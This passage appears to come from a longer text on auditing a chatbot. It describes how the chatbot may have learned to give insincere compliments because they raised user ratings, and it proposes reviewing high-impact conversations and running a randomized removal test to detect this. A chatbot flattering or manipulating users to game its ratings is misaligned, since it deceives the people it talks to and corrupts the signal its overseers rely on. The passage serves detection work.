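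Some manipulation would still look like good conversation. A reviewer may not be able to tell whether a compliment was sincere encouragement or one the chatbot had learned to give because it raised ratings. It would help to read the conversations that produced the largest changes in ratings alongside a random sample. If the same compliment kept appearing before large changes, the developer could remove it for a random half of new users and see whether their ratings and their gifts to opponents still changed as much.
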